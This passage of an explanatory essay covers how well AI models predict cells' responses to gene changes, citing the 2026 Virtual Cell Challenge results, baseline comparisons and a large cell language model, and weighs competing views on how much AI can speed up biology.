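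That kind of transfer matters most in medicine, because biologists can't grow many diseased or rare cells well enough to experiment on them. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) therefore asked for the effects of turning down genes in cell lines that the entrants had seen only in their normal state. The results came out in November. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top five teams all started from responses that someone had measured in other cells and adjusted them to the new ones. This was possible because at least 277 of the 300 test genes already appeared in public experiments on other cell lines. The leading models were still wrong in two consistent ways:

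| | Leading models | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between different cells' responses to the same change | 0.77 to 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Typical number of genes that respond clearly | About 500 for the winner, 122 to 136 for the third-placed team | 22 to 44 |

The models had learned much more about what cells have in common than about how they differ. An adviser to the Arc Institute said the models added little beyond what a measurement from another cell line already provides.

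The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44, and the runner-up scored 0.33. Illumina (2026) credited its Billion Cell Atlas, a huge collection of such experiments. Illumina sells the machines that produce these data, so it has a reason to emphasise them, but Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion. Their most accurate method was a linear model trained on gene-change experiments in a different cell line, while training on cells in their normal state helped very little. But the ranking didn't depend on data alone. The runner-up was a team of two independent researchers who had cleaned and combined 222 public datasets.

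Some evidence also suggests that better methods could get more out of existing data. *The Delta Gap* (2026) found that a simple linear baseline still beat the deep-learning models it tested. It also tested predicting a gene's effect by copying the effects of similar genes. The predictions had a correlation of 0.211 with the measured changes when a model had to work out which genes were similar, and 0.592 when the researchers used the true answers to choose them. The data therefore already contained the comparisons needed for better predictions, although 0.592 may be out of reach because no real method can look at the answers.

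Some newer models do beat the baselines. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) reports this for a model designed to separate the effects of a change from everything else in the cell. Google DeepMind and its partners made the broadest claim in December. Their paper, *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026), describes a language model trained on 564 million cells. The model predicts only how a response differs from the average one, so learning the average does not improve its score. Across 32 tests, it recovered 49% of the signal recoverable given the experimental noise. Predicting the average response recovered 33%, and the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage recovered 31%.

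Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to screen 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein that engineered immune cells can recognise. They tested some of the model's suggestions in the laboratory. Several increased the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effects varied between cell lines. A model that misses half the signal can therefore already help researchers choose experiments, though it is far from replacing them.

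### How far intelligence can speed up science

In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, listed factors that would limit even a very intelligent AI. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take time. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where even clever theorists can't choose between theories without a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict much further ahead than we can now. He also listed human institutions, such as laws and clinical trials, and the laws of physics.

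Even so, Amodei expects AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. Over time, an AI could find ways around most of the limits, for instance by inventing a laboratory test that replaces slow animal experiments. Amodei argues that much of biology's past progress came from a few new tools for measuring and changing cells, and that more intelligence could produce such tools much faster.

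The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical. In a 2025 essay, they argued that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread. Much of the knowledge an AI would need can come only from experiments in the real world, including on patients, and they think societies won't and shouldn't allow those experiments to multiply rapidly. They also suspect that in many prediction tasks, people are already almost as accurate as the randomness of events allows.

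The last point doesn't hold for cell responses. Repeated experiments show how much of a response is noise, and the best broad model recovers only half of what could be predicted given that noise. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier work on flawed evaluations applies better. In 2023 they reported that information about the test data had leaked into models' training in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. The cell models were instead evaluated with weak baselines and flattering measures, which also made them look better than they were.

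Both sides accept that experiments take time, so the speedup depends on how much an AI can shorten them. Suppose a project takes ten years, with six spent thinking and planning and four spent waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks instantly would finish in four years, which is 2.5 times as fast. To reach Amodei's tenfold speedup, it would also have to cut the experiments from four years to one.

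Better predictions can do this only for some experiments. About 90% of drugs fail in clinical trials, so companies need about ten attempts for each success. If a model raised the success rate to 50%, they would need about two. That would save a lot of money, but little time if the ten trials could have run side by side, because each trial still has to follow its patients for as long as before. Better predictions save much more time when researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next, as the builders of a molecular factory probably would.
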